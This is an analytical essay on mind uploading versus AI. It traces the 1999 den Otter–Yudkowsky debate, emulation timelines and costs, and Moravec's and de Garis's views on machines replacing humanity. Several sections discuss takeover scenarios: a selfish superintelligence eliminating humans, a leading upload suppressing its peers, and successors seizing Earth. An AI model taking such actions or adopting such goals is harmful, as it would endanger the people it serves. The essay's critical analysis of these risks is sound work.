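Yudkowsky called this "bordering on the absurd" because the technologies would arrive in the wrong order. He expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI beyond human level in 2020, uploading in 2040, and uploading for ordinary people in 2060. He took the 2040 date from Ralph Merkle's work on analysing brains, and understood it as the date when a project as large as the Manhattan Project could upload one person, probably destroying the brain.

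Den Otter's plan therefore required somebody to prevent both AI and a war fought with nanotechnology for decades. He answered that he needed to hold off war for only 25 years and AI for 20, since he meant to be in the first wave of uploads. He advised others who were serious about survival to get rich.

The two men also disagreed about the danger of waiting. Yudkowsky thought that one person in a laboratory could build a complete arsenal of self-replicating weapons within hours. In March 1999 he had given humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving. Den Otter pointed out that there had been no nuclear war in the 50 years since the bomb. He thought that people might fight nanotechnology or flee from it into space, but that nobody could hide from a hostile superintelligence.

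A simple condition shows how much depended on these estimates. Let a be the chance that AI turns out well, u the chance that uploading does, and h the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone. If den Otter could hold AI back for 20 years, waiting would be the better choice when

$$u\,(1-h)^{20} > a.$$

Den Otter put u at up to 50 percent for the people who took part. Yudkowsky called 10 percent an extremely pessimistic value for a. With those values, waiting is the better choice if the yearly risk of war is below about 7.7 percent. But Yudkowsky's usual estimate of a was 50 percent, which makes the two choices equally good if there is no risk of war and waiting worse if there is any.

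Nobody has yet built the weapons Yudkowsky feared, so den Otter was closer to being right about the danger of waiting. Yudkowsky was right that AI would advance faster than uploading. Den Otter also had no convincing way to hold AI back, although he joked that stopping Yudkowsky wouldn't be hard. Yudkowsky replied that one bullet would delay AI by a few years at most. It would also kill someone working on the human intelligence enhancement that den Otter wanted.

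Billy Brown, another list member, thought both uploading and its supporters' schedules were too ambitious. Brown recommended neural interfaces and brain implants, which could make people more intelligent long before anyone could upload. People would then move into software gradually, and much of the population would already be running mostly on computers by the time complete uploads were possible.

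### Survival and selfishness

Den Otter expected any superintelligence to be selfish. He thought humans had evolved altruism and honour because they were weak and had to cooperate. He believed a mind that could supply all its own needs would shed these "vestigial handicaps" and get rid of potential competitors, including humans. He argued that this would be rational because everything else depends on survival.

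Yudkowsky replied that survival is a means to most goals, but not all. For example, someone who wanted to maximise human pleasure might sensibly die in a raid on people trying to prevent it. He accused den Otter of moving from "useful for most goals" to "useful for all goals", "a goal in itself", and finally "the only rational goal". Den Otter had already conceded that survival was strictly an auxiliary goal, though he thought every mind must include it.

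Yudkowsky was right about the logic, but den Otter still had reason to be afraid. A mind that values its own existence only as a means to other goals may still remove anyone who could stop it. Human safety depends on whether the mind's final goals give it a reason to keep humans alive.

Yudkowsky thought such goals might come from reason. In his view, a selfish mind makes an extra assumption, that it is special, which a rational mind would drop. He called altruism "the default state of intelligence", by which he meant doing what is right rather than feeling affection for others. Den Otter answered that pleasure is better than death, and that if symmetry between beings required him to kill himself, he would ignore it.

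Neither man showed that reason can determine a mind's goals. Impartiality rules out giving oneself special treatment, but it doesn't settle what to want for everybody. A perfectly impartial mind could want to cover every planet with solar panels. Yudkowsky claimed that a mind could start with no goals and merely assume that some choices are better than others, but it couldn't work out from that assumption which ones are better.

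Yudkowsky's stronger argument against uploads was that if great intelligence makes every mind selfish, it would make an uploaded human selfish too. An upload would then be no kinder than an AI, and so little of den Otter would remain that it would hardly matter whether the process had started with him or with Bill Gates. Den Otter said it mattered to him because he wanted to experience the ascent personally. Although this was a reason for him to want to go first, other people still had no reason to prefer him to an AI.

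If minds do not all end up with the same goals, an upload has an advantage because it starts with human values, whereas an AI's makers have to find a way to give it values. In 1999, Yudkowsky thought giving an AI values was easy, and wrote that he already knew how to program altruism.

Yet he did not claim that the result would be safe. He said his guess about whether superintelligences would be benevolent was no better than a coin flip. He put the chance that they would be at 10 percent on some days and 70 percent on others. He thought AI was humanity's best chance even at 10 percent. He added that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived, and that he was willing to die if an AI with the right goals had no use for him.

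He found the night sky hard to reconcile with any theory of what such minds want. He asked why, if they wanted resources, none from an older civilisation had already consumed the Earth. Den Otter thought humanity might be first. When Yudkowsky raised the puzzle again that November, Stross suggested that it had happened too far away for the effects to have reached us. The sky is weak evidence in any case, because nobody would be left to observe it from a planet that had been consumed.

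### Whether a group could rise together

Den Otter's plan also required the uploads to trust one another. Yudkowsky saw "Ze-ro" chance of upgrading a large group while keeping its members equally intelligent. Den Otter suggested that AIs without consciousness might keep them equal for a time, but accepted that "sooner or later it's every upload for himself".

Even a short lead could be decisive. Suppose each upgrade takes a year of an upload's subjective time and doubles its speed. The first upgrade takes a calendar year, the second six months, and the third three months. If one upload in a group starts a day before the others, then shortly before the end of the second year it will be running a million times faster than a human, while the others will be running 512 times faster. Hardware limits would eventually stop this growth, and the others could catch up if they all faced the same limit.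 But the leader might already have used its advantage to stop them.

Den Otter expected the uploads to compromise, because a fight could kill them all. More argued that even extremely powerful minds would benefit from cooperation and exchange. Den Otter couldn't imagine why a being that could expand its own mind at will would need peers. If he was right, that counts against his own plan, because a member who got ahead would have no reason to wait for the others.

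He also had a plan for testing upgrades. Researchers would first upload animals, then eager but "clueless" volunteers such as video gamers. Once uploaded himself, he would run copies of himself at very slow speed, try different settings on them, and then end the copies or merge with them. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed. Den Otter had wondered whether someone could surgically remove their free will.

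This would have made the copies as expendable as he feared humans would be to an AI. It would also have spoiled the test, since a copy without free will would not show what an intact mind would do with more power. Gradual changes would also take longer to notice in slow copies. If a copy ran at a tenth of his speed, he would wait ten subjective years to see how a year with the new settings affected it.

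### How Yudkowsky's position changed

The two men, or others who shared their views, went on arguing that autumn under the heading "Uploads and betrayal". An opponent told Yudkowsky that by switching on an AI he would pass judgement on the whole world with his own finite wisdom. Yudkowsky answered that the AI, not he, would pass judgement, and that he was not the smartest being in the chain. His opponent had the better case, because someone still had to decide to switch the AI on, and its judgement would depend on what Yudkowsky had built.

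By the following March, Yudkowsky had changed his proposal. *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described a "Sysop Mind", an AI that would offer everyone the chance to upload and prevent them from harming each other. It would have to stay more intelligent than all of them and control their access to the physical world. He argued that an AI with the goal of giving humans every opportunity would defeat that goal if it took all the resources. He still thought some unknown force might override the goals the AI's makers gave it.

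He also accused den Otter of being prejudiced against AIs. He thought humans and AIs lay on a continuum of possible minds, so anyone who could use a human for a task could also build an AI to do it. That may be true in principle, but a technician can copy a brain without knowing how it produces compassion, whereas someone building a compassionate AI has to find a way to produce it.

Yudkowsky later rejected the view he had defended in 1999. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he wrote that he had been gravely mistaken to believe that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it. He came to think that an AI would pursue whatever goals its design gave it, including mistaken ones. He is now one of the best-known opponents of building superhuman AI. He was still debating AI futures with More and Sandberg more than 26 years after the exchange with den Otter, according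 to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

His change of mind removes the most optimistic part of his case for AI, but it does not affect his argument about timing or his doubts about uploads. In 1999 he said he would rather trust an AI than himself, even from a selfish point of view, because human minds are messy and did not evolve to tolerate changes to their architecture.

### What a copied mind would bring with it

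The main attraction of an upload is that nobody would have to explain human values to it. A faithful copy would have all of the original person's traits, including her kindness and sense of fairness. The people making the upload could choose someone whose friends and colleagues had watched her behave well for decades, a record that no AI has.

All of this depends on how accurate the copy is. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, separates the problem into scanning a particular brain and learning the rules by which neurons respond and change. The rules for change are the greater worry, because without them an upload could not learn or form new memories. They also seem sensitive to small chemical differences. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory, and lack of sleep prevents people from retaining what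 they have learned. According to the memo, an upload with slightly wrong rules would probably be recognisable but have a different personality, like someone after long exposure to a drug.

Even a perfect copy of a person could be dangerous, because humans are ambitious and many have abused power. Den Otter, for example, wrote that total control was better than control, called people who would not join his project lemmings, and announced that he was "The One". A project that relied on volunteers would attract many people like him, because people who want power have a good reason to volunteer.

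Screening could exclude dangerous candidates for uploading, but nobody has a record of behaving well as a superintelligence. Making someone much more intelligent would change her far more than giving her an antidepressant, and an upload who made the change herself would have to use her altered mind to judge the result.

The memo's author doubts that an upload would be more trustworthy than an AI even without such changes. He expects researchers to have spent far more effort on testing AIs, and to understand their internal states better. The point about testing is persuasive, but the one about internal states is less so. Researchers could record every simulated neuron in an upload, just as they can record every number in an AI, and in both cases the hard part is knowing what the recording means. He also notes that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human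 writing. But someone can understand what people value without caring about it, as a clever fraudster does.

The first uploads might have little power. The memo estimates that one would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI processors and would run at most about five times as fast as a human. Such an upload could not hide or multiply quickly, so humans would have time to test it. But it could not protect them from an AI that thought much faster unless it had the enhancements that make people worry about uploads.

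### Choosing the first person

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, ask whom to upload first. They think an upload would inevitably become superintelligent. They compare the choice to deciding what sort of god humanity would like to have, and would not leave it to a popular election.

Feygin and colleagues draw on how institutions have made choices similar to choosing the first person to upload. The first American astronauts were volunteers who trained for a year, and Feygin and colleagues want something similar for candidates, so that the project can get to know them and they have time to withdraw. The Human Genome Project barred its own laboratory staff from donating DNA because they might have felt pressured to. Feygin and colleagues would likewise bar everyone involved in the uploading project, along with their families, from being candidates. The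 genome project could hide its donors' names, but the first person uploaded would be famous and might be attacked by opponents of artificial life.

They suggest an age between 21, for maturity, and 65, the limit for airline pilots. The candidate should dislike conflict, value close relationships, and have long been satisfied with life. They favour achievement, independence and excitement from a psychological list of ten basic values, because these tend to go with satisfaction. They also favour concern for other people and for nature, and want someone less motivated by power and tradition.

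Some of these traits could bring both benefits and risks. A person who loves novelty and achievement may be happy, but she may also be the first to experiment on her own mind. Feygin and colleagues took the link between values and happiness from studies of people living ordinary lives, and it might not hold for someone who can rewrite her own moods.

They also want the first upload to be a competent researcher in a relevant field. If the purpose is to keep AI under control, an obvious choice would be a team of AI safety researchers, who could work faster as uploads and check one another. A team of different people would be harder to corrupt than copies of one person. But many of the best candidates would probably have advised the uploading project, so the rule against staff would exclude them. The team members would also have to upgrade together or trust whoever went first, which would recreate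 den Otter's problem on a smaller scale.

### Partial brain emulations

Some people who fear AI oppose research on human brain emulation even though they think a finished upload would be extremely useful. They argue that long before anyone could run a whole person, laboratories would have partial emulations that reproduce some of the brain's functions, and would know how to make more. AI companies could then use what made those emulations intelligent without including what makes people humane.

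On this argument, a programme that solves anything from 5 to 95 percent of the problem does more harm than good. Let p be the chance that it produces a working upload in time to help, B the benefit if it does, r the chance that it gives AI developers something important along the way, and D the damage from that. The programme is worthwhile only if

$$pB > rD.$$

If p is 2 percent and r is 20 percent, for example, the benefit has to be more than ten times the damage. The critics expect r to be much larger than p, because any project that could finish would produce powerful partial results first.

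Researchers lack the data to model every process in a neuron, so they might use machine learning to fill the gaps. This short cut would make an upload less safe, because training can make a model more capable without making it more human. The upload might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then become less like one as its artificial parts came to control its behavior.

One way round this would be a secret project, but it would need thousands of workers from many disciplines and would have to stay secret for years. Another would be to copy the brain without trying to understand it, but researchers would still have to test models of small pieces, and the tools for copying a whole brain would also copy part of one. A model that omitted learning would be safer, but perhaps no more useful than existing language models.

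However, the critics accept that mapping the brain's wiring may be less harmful than working out how it learns, and some of their allies are enthusiastic about mapping it. These allies distinguish the cortex, which they think runs one fairly uniform learning method, from the thousands of small groups of neurons behind drives such as loneliness and compassion. AI developers would mostly want to understand the cortex, while anyone hoping to build a kind AI would want to understand the small groups. Laboratories now characterise only about ten of these groups a year, and a wiring map could show which ones to study.

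Supporters of emulation also reply that they would start with flies and mice, whose emulations could not take over the world, and would learn from each one whether the method worked. Critics answer that somebody else could enlarge the emulated mouse's cortex and train it. Supporters also say that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. But if brains contain nothing useful that AI lacks, then although partial emulations are harmless, a finished upload would not give humans much of an advantage over AI.

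It is unclear how large the damage would be. The critics concede that AI research has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, but they think this is because neuroscientists have been able to emulate so little. By the 2026 memo's estimate, spending $100 million on brain emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. A much larger or luckier programme could have a bigger effect, and the critics worry mainly about programmes that come close to succeeding.

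### Which would come first

Hanson's 1994 scenario depended on uploads arriving before human-level AI. He may still be right that copying a brain requires no theory of how it thinks, but building AI hasn't required such a theory either. Engineers train large networks on huge amounts of data, and the networks develop abilities that the engineers can't fully explain.

METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled human would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Meanwhile, no one has convincingly emulated a worm. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and even that is not for a copy of a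 particular person.

The memo therefore finds almost no overlap between the likely dates for uploading and those for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match humans at most intellectual work. It predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It also argues that a superhuman AI could speed up the software side of uploading but would still have to wait for chemistry and living cells.

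| Stage | Work that software cannot replace | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning how neurons change | Growing neurons, stimulating them and measuring the results | 3 to 12 months |
| Testing on mice | Scanning a brain, emulating it and comparing its behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Copying a person | Preparing and photographing a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

Most of the stages have to be done in sequence, so together they take 7 to 20 months. A careful project would add a stage with monkeys. It would also observe an upload for a long time before trusting it, since errors in learning or mood might take months to appear.

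The upload would then be expensive, with running costs of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour according to the memo. At $40,000 an hour and one to five times human speed, the work a human does in an hour would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as hiring a senior professional at $200 an hour. An AI would cost even less than the professional. Such uploads would make sense only for work that required a particular human mind.

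The memo's author concludes that the safety case for uploads is weak and that funding them before AGI is probably not worthwhile. He sees one situation in which it might help: governments agree to stop developing AI, and uploads arrive before the agreement collapses. Suppose the agreement has a chance h of collapsing each month, uploads take T months to build, and early funding saves Δ months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is roughly

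$$\Delta\, h\, e^{-hT}.$$

He estimates that $100 million would save 0.3 months out of 12. The chance is then at most 0.9 percent, and he uses 0.3 percent as a more realistic figure. He also gives a 1 percent chance to a world in which such an agreement exists and uploads are useful, and supposes that having uploads in that world would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying 0.3 percent by the last two figures gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

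The last two figures are guesses, and someone who thought an international halt to AI was likely could easily get a result ten times higher. The order of events is a more serious obstacle for anyone who wants uploads as a safe alternative to AI. On the memo's fastest schedule, a superhuman AI would design the experiments, reconstruct the brain and help judge whether the copy was accurate, so humans would have to trust that AI before they could trust the upload.

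## Whether it would be acceptable for digital minds to replace humanity

In 1999 Yudkowsky was willing to die if an AI with the right goals had no use for him. That was a moral judgement, independent of any forecast about what digital minds will do. Leitl badly wanted to survive the machines he forecast, which would consume inhabited planets, while Moravec was cheerful about his forecast that machines would displace humanity. Someone could even expect uploads to be perfectly kind to biological humans and still think little would be lost if humans disappeared.

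### Humanity's children

Moravec's case for succession starts from the idea that people have two kinds of heredity. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes one as biological, carried by DNA, and the other as cultural, passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and lately machines. Culture changes much faster than DNA, but so far it has needed humans to sustain it. *Mind Children* had argued that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job". Moravec also thought that much of what people learn is lost when they die, even though their genes usually survive in relatives.

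In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) lets the audience choose whether to describe the outcome as humanity producing "a worthy successor" or transforming itself into something new. He was more definite a year later. *Superhumanism*, Platt's profile for *Wired*, quotes him as saying that robots will be "a continuation of us" and will no more make humanity extinct than a new generation of children makes adults extinct.

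The artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky took up the same comparison in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He expected people to replace their brains part by part until they had become machines, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He also complained that traditional ethics treats only individuals as valuable, and he wanted cultures and sciences to count as well.

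The argument needs three assumptions: that the best of humanity lies in its minds and culture, that machines would inherit these, and that leaving the world to one's heirs is no disaster. The first is plausible, since parents who adopt pass on none of their genes, yet few of them think their family has ended. The other two are much less plausible.

### What the heirs would keep

Moravec's 1994 talk describes a population of "Exes" living in space. Some are ex-humans, who have replaced their bodies and brains with machinery, and others are ex-companies, robot companies whose parent firms have failed. He expects ex-humans to stay decent because he sees no reason why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. He expects ex-companies to keep much of the corporate law that people built into them. Exes would remember one another's conduct forever, so cheating would have lasting consequences. Each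 would keep its basic principles in a "constitution" that it rarely altered, while it redesigned everything else about itself.

This is a serious answer to the worry about value drift, but Moravec weakens it himself. He says that constitutions will occasionally change, that Exes with more effective ones will multiply, and that natural selection will ultimately determine which survive. Decency would therefore last only where it helped Exes survive and multiply. It probably would help in dealings between Exes, who trade inventions and skills, but a biological human would have little to offer them.

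Moravec also expects an Ex that falls behind its neighbours to be "eaten", with its matter, energy and useful thoughts reorganised to serve another's goals. He thinks this may routinely happen to people who stay on Earth too long before converting. For example, a mathematician's best proof might survive, but her love for her brother would survive only if the Ex that absorbed her had a use for it.

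Moravec also hoped that the machines would bring people back. He told Platt that they could reconstruct human society by tracing atomic events backwards in time, then use data compression to leave out whatever wasn't important. This looks impossible in practice, because much of the information about past events has left the Earth as light that nobody can overtake. A less demanding version is to copy people before they are gone. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* includes an extract from a draft of Moravec's next book, in which an expanding "cyberspace" memorises everything as it consumes it. The creatures it absorbs may go on living as simulations without noticing, and Moravec considers them more secure than before because powerful minds now value them.

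Whether anyone would survive this depends on whether the pattern view is true. Even if it is, somebody would have uploaded an entire planet without its inhabitants' consent, and the simulated people would last only as long as their patrons stayed interested in them.

### Choice, decline and killing

How acceptable replacement would be depends more on how it happened than on how capable the successors were. Everyone might choose to upload, biological humans might dwindle while uploads multiplied, or someone might kill the remaining biological humans. Moravec's writings include versions of all three.

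Moravec describes the version based on choice in the 1994 talk. Taxes on robot companies fund a pension for every human from birth. People who stay on Earth may improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wants to go further must give up their legal standing as a human, including police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they get enough money to start a homestead in space and complete freedom there. Moravec suggests that voters might let them leave behind a copy altered to prefer staying.

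If people uploaded freely, comparing digital minds to humanity's children would understate the continuity between them. Children outlive their parents, but on the pattern view the people who uploaded would themselves survive. If that view is false, each of them would have made a fatal mistake, but nobody would have robbed or killed anyone else. Something could still be lost without anyone being wronged, as a language is lost when its last speakers raise their children in another one.

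But it is hard to keep the choice free. A person who converts because Exes will otherwise eat her is not choosing freely. Young children could not consent, so the last biological parents would have to decide for them. Moravec told Platt that the market would leave everyone a choice, since people would decide whether to buy a cleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and so on. But buying a cleaning robot does not mean agreeing to the end of humanity, and a neighbour who buys nothing loses her place in the world too. When Platt asked about people who did not welcome this sort of progress, Moravec said they would get used to it.

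The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) reports a similar view from the AI industry. It opens with a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He said they could upload themselves instead. This is one guest's paraphrase of one host, so it is weak evidence of how common the opinion is. But the host seems to have assumed that everyone would make the choice he found attractive, and that assumption needs an argument.

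A gradual decline in the human population is harder to judge, because whether it is wrong depends on why people have few children. If each generation were half the size of the last, eight billion people would fall below one million after 13 generations, or roughly 390 years, even if no one died early. It is hard to say whom the uploads wronged if people preferred small families, but if people could not afford children because uploads had outbid them for land and food, the uploads would have slowly dispossessed them.

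The comparison with children fits the innocent kind of decline fairly well, but parents make way for their children because they age and die. Moravec would let people on Earth perfect their longevity, so they would not need to make way for that reason, and it would be odd for the young to hurry them.

Moravec expected humanity to end abruptly. He told Platt that minds in space would eventually want the Earth for their own purposes, that humans would not last long after that, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless". The comparison with children does not justify killing people. A son who murders his parents for their house does wrong even if he would have inherited it, and the murder is no better for being painless. If anything, calling uploads humanity's children suggests that they would owe humans something.

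The comparison also fails because an engineer who builds humanity's successor decides for everyone, whereas a couple who have a baby do not normally put their neighbours' lives at risk. Moravec did not consistently treat the machines as his children, either. In the 1994 talk he recommended keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", arguing that engineers can build a robot to enjoy serving. He thought that enslaving a human took force and indoctrination, so this plan would not suit uploaded humans.

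### What the living can claim

Moravec and Minsky mostly ask whether the future would contain more intelligence, knowledge and experience. One objection is that people are not interchangeable. Bostrom makes this objection with a thought experiment in which someone painlessly kills all six billion people then alive and instantly replaces them with six billion very similar people. The world afterwards contains about as much happiness and culture as before. Bostrom says people should still strongly resist the exchange, because six billion people would die against their will.

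A defender of succession could reply that Bostrom's replacements are no better than the originals, and that the exchange might be worth making if the newcomers were a thousand times happier and wiser. But their happiness would do nothing for the people who died. On this view, each living person has a claim not to be killed, and no amount of welfare in other lives cancels it. Someone who thinks morality consists of adding up welfare will disagree, because for them the case against killing depends on the total.

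Bostrom's concern about existential risk would not by itself rule out replacing humanity with digital minds. He defines an existential risk as a threat to annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If uploads killed every biological human and then flourished for a billion years, neither would have happened. His objection to the killing has to come from his separate view that human beings are not disposable.

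He thinks it could be reasonable to prefer that future people be posthuman, if their lives would be more worthwhile, and he wants everyone now alive to have the chance to become posthuman. About 150,000 people die every day without that chance, which he gives as a reason to hurry, but he makes safety the most basic requirement. A rough calculation supports putting safety first. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, as many as die in about 530 days. Even if the new technology ended all death on the day it arrived, delaying it by nearly a year and a half would be justified if the delay reduced the risk by that much.

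Respecting the claims of living people would not protect the human species. Once everyone alive today has died of natural causes, none of them can complain that no more humans followed, and neither can people who never exist. These claims are therefore a reason to oppose killing, but little reason to oppose voluntary uploading or a freely chosen decline. In the 1997 exchange about careless posthumans, Sandberg wrote that he was looking for ways to ensure human survival even in the very long run, and even if the ethics of humanity's descendants changed. Moravec relied on the successors remaining decent, but Sandberg worried about the uncertainty of the future and wanted humans to survive even if the successors did not stay decent. Sandberg's approach is more prudent because human extinction would be very hard to reverse, while a decision to wait would not be.

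### Builders, opponents and people who want to convert

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains in Japan and China, expected people to fight a war over this disagreement. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he expected the consequences of brain-like computers to become the main global political issue of the 21st century. He calls a godlike machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". *The Artilect War*, a later paper, divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build artilects; Terrans, who want to stop them; and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains. People who upload themselves gradually and then enhance their minds would count as Cyborgs.

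The Cosmists argue mainly from scale. They say that human concerns look pathetic because people live only 80 years in a universe billions of years old, and that humanity's destiny is to be a stepping stone to something higher. De Garis estimates that a brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second and that a handheld artilect could process 10⁴⁰. If value depended on processing speed, one such device would matter about 125 trillion times as much as all eight billion humans together, and it could rightly kill them to avoid a moment's inconvenience. Few people would accept this, and presumably most Cosmists wouldn't either. Even if scale is a reason to want artilects to exist, it doesn't justify their killing anyone.

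The Terrans argue that artilects might regard humans as pests, and that the Cosmists are selfish because they gamble with other people's lives as well as their own. This complaint is fair, but de Garis expects the Terrans to act on it by killing millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs before any artilect exists, in order to save billions. They would have to strike early because they would lose if they waited. Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict by having everyone convert, but Terrans see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, so the conversions would only alarm them. People becoming digital minds could then be the first to die, killed by humans who considered them expendable. Anyone who objects to killing humans for the sake of better successors should also object to these killings, unless no other defence is left.

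His forecast of billions of deaths is weak. He extrapolates from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million deaths), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million), but no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also reports that when he asks audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, they usually split somewhere between 60–40 and 40–60. He doesn't say how many people voted, and people who attend such talks are not typical. Someone could also vote to accept the risk without being content to see humanity replaced.

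Moravec's plan to send converts into space postpones the question of what the successors owe to humans and gives the successors time to become much stronger. According to Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Moravec expected the machines in space to leave the Earth alone for some time, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists there and try to destroy them. Moravec's prediction that the minds in space will come back for the Earth would give the Terrans some reason to do so.

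### If the successors felt nothing

Everything Moravec and Minsky hoped to pass on, except information, requires someone to experience it. If uploads behave like people but feel nothing, a galaxy full of them would contain no pleasure, curiosity or love. Neither man worried much about this. Moravec told Blair that a robot that models other minds and applies those models to its own behaviour would have something very close to human consciousness. According to Platt, Moravec answers sceptics by asking how anyone could prove that a machine that seems conscious, and claims to be, is not. Minsky dismissed the doubters, who he thought assumed a magical spark with no detectable properties.

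Nobody could prove that uploads lack consciousness, but that should not reassure someone deciding whether to let the only minds known to be conscious disappear. If consciousness depends on biology, as some theorists hold, then no upload would be conscious, however many there were.

A simple calculation shows how much the doubt should matter to someone who adds up value. Let V be the value of humanity's future, S the value of the successors' future if they are conscious, and c the probability that they are. Suppose that leaving humans alone would cost the successors a fraction ε of what they could otherwise achieve. Replacing humanity then has an expected value of cS, and sharing the world has V + c(1 − ε)S. Sharing is better when

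$$V > c\,\varepsilon\,S.$$

If the successors could use the whole output of the Sun, sparing the Earth would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of it. Even if they were certainly conscious, their future would have to be worth more than 2.2 billion times humanity's for replacement to have the higher expected value. If they were only 50 percent likely to be conscious, it would have to be worth more than 4.4 billion times as much. Early uploads, however, would be confined to the Earth. If sharing it meant giving up half the resources they could otherwise use, and they were 50 percent likely to be conscious, replacement would have the higher expected value once their future was worth more than four times humanity's. During that period, biological humans could not rely on this kind of calculation for protection and would need the claim not to be killed.

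Uncertainty changes the verdict most for voluntary uploading, which otherwise looks the least objectionable. If everyone uploaded and functionalism turned out to be false, all human experience would end without anyone having done wrong. The uploads would not notice, and would keep reporting that uploading had succeeded. This is a reason to want some people to stay biological as insurance, even if uploading becomes safe, cheap and popular. Nobody should force them to, but a society of uploads could encourage them by offering land, money and good medicine.

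Doubt about whether uploads are conscious would also grow over time. Chalmers's replacement argument covers copies that preserve the causal organisation of a brain. An upload who had spent a thousand years redesigning her mind, exchanging ideas with minds that were once companies, would no longer have that organisation. The argument would therefore not show that she was still conscious, even if it showed that she was conscious when first uploaded.
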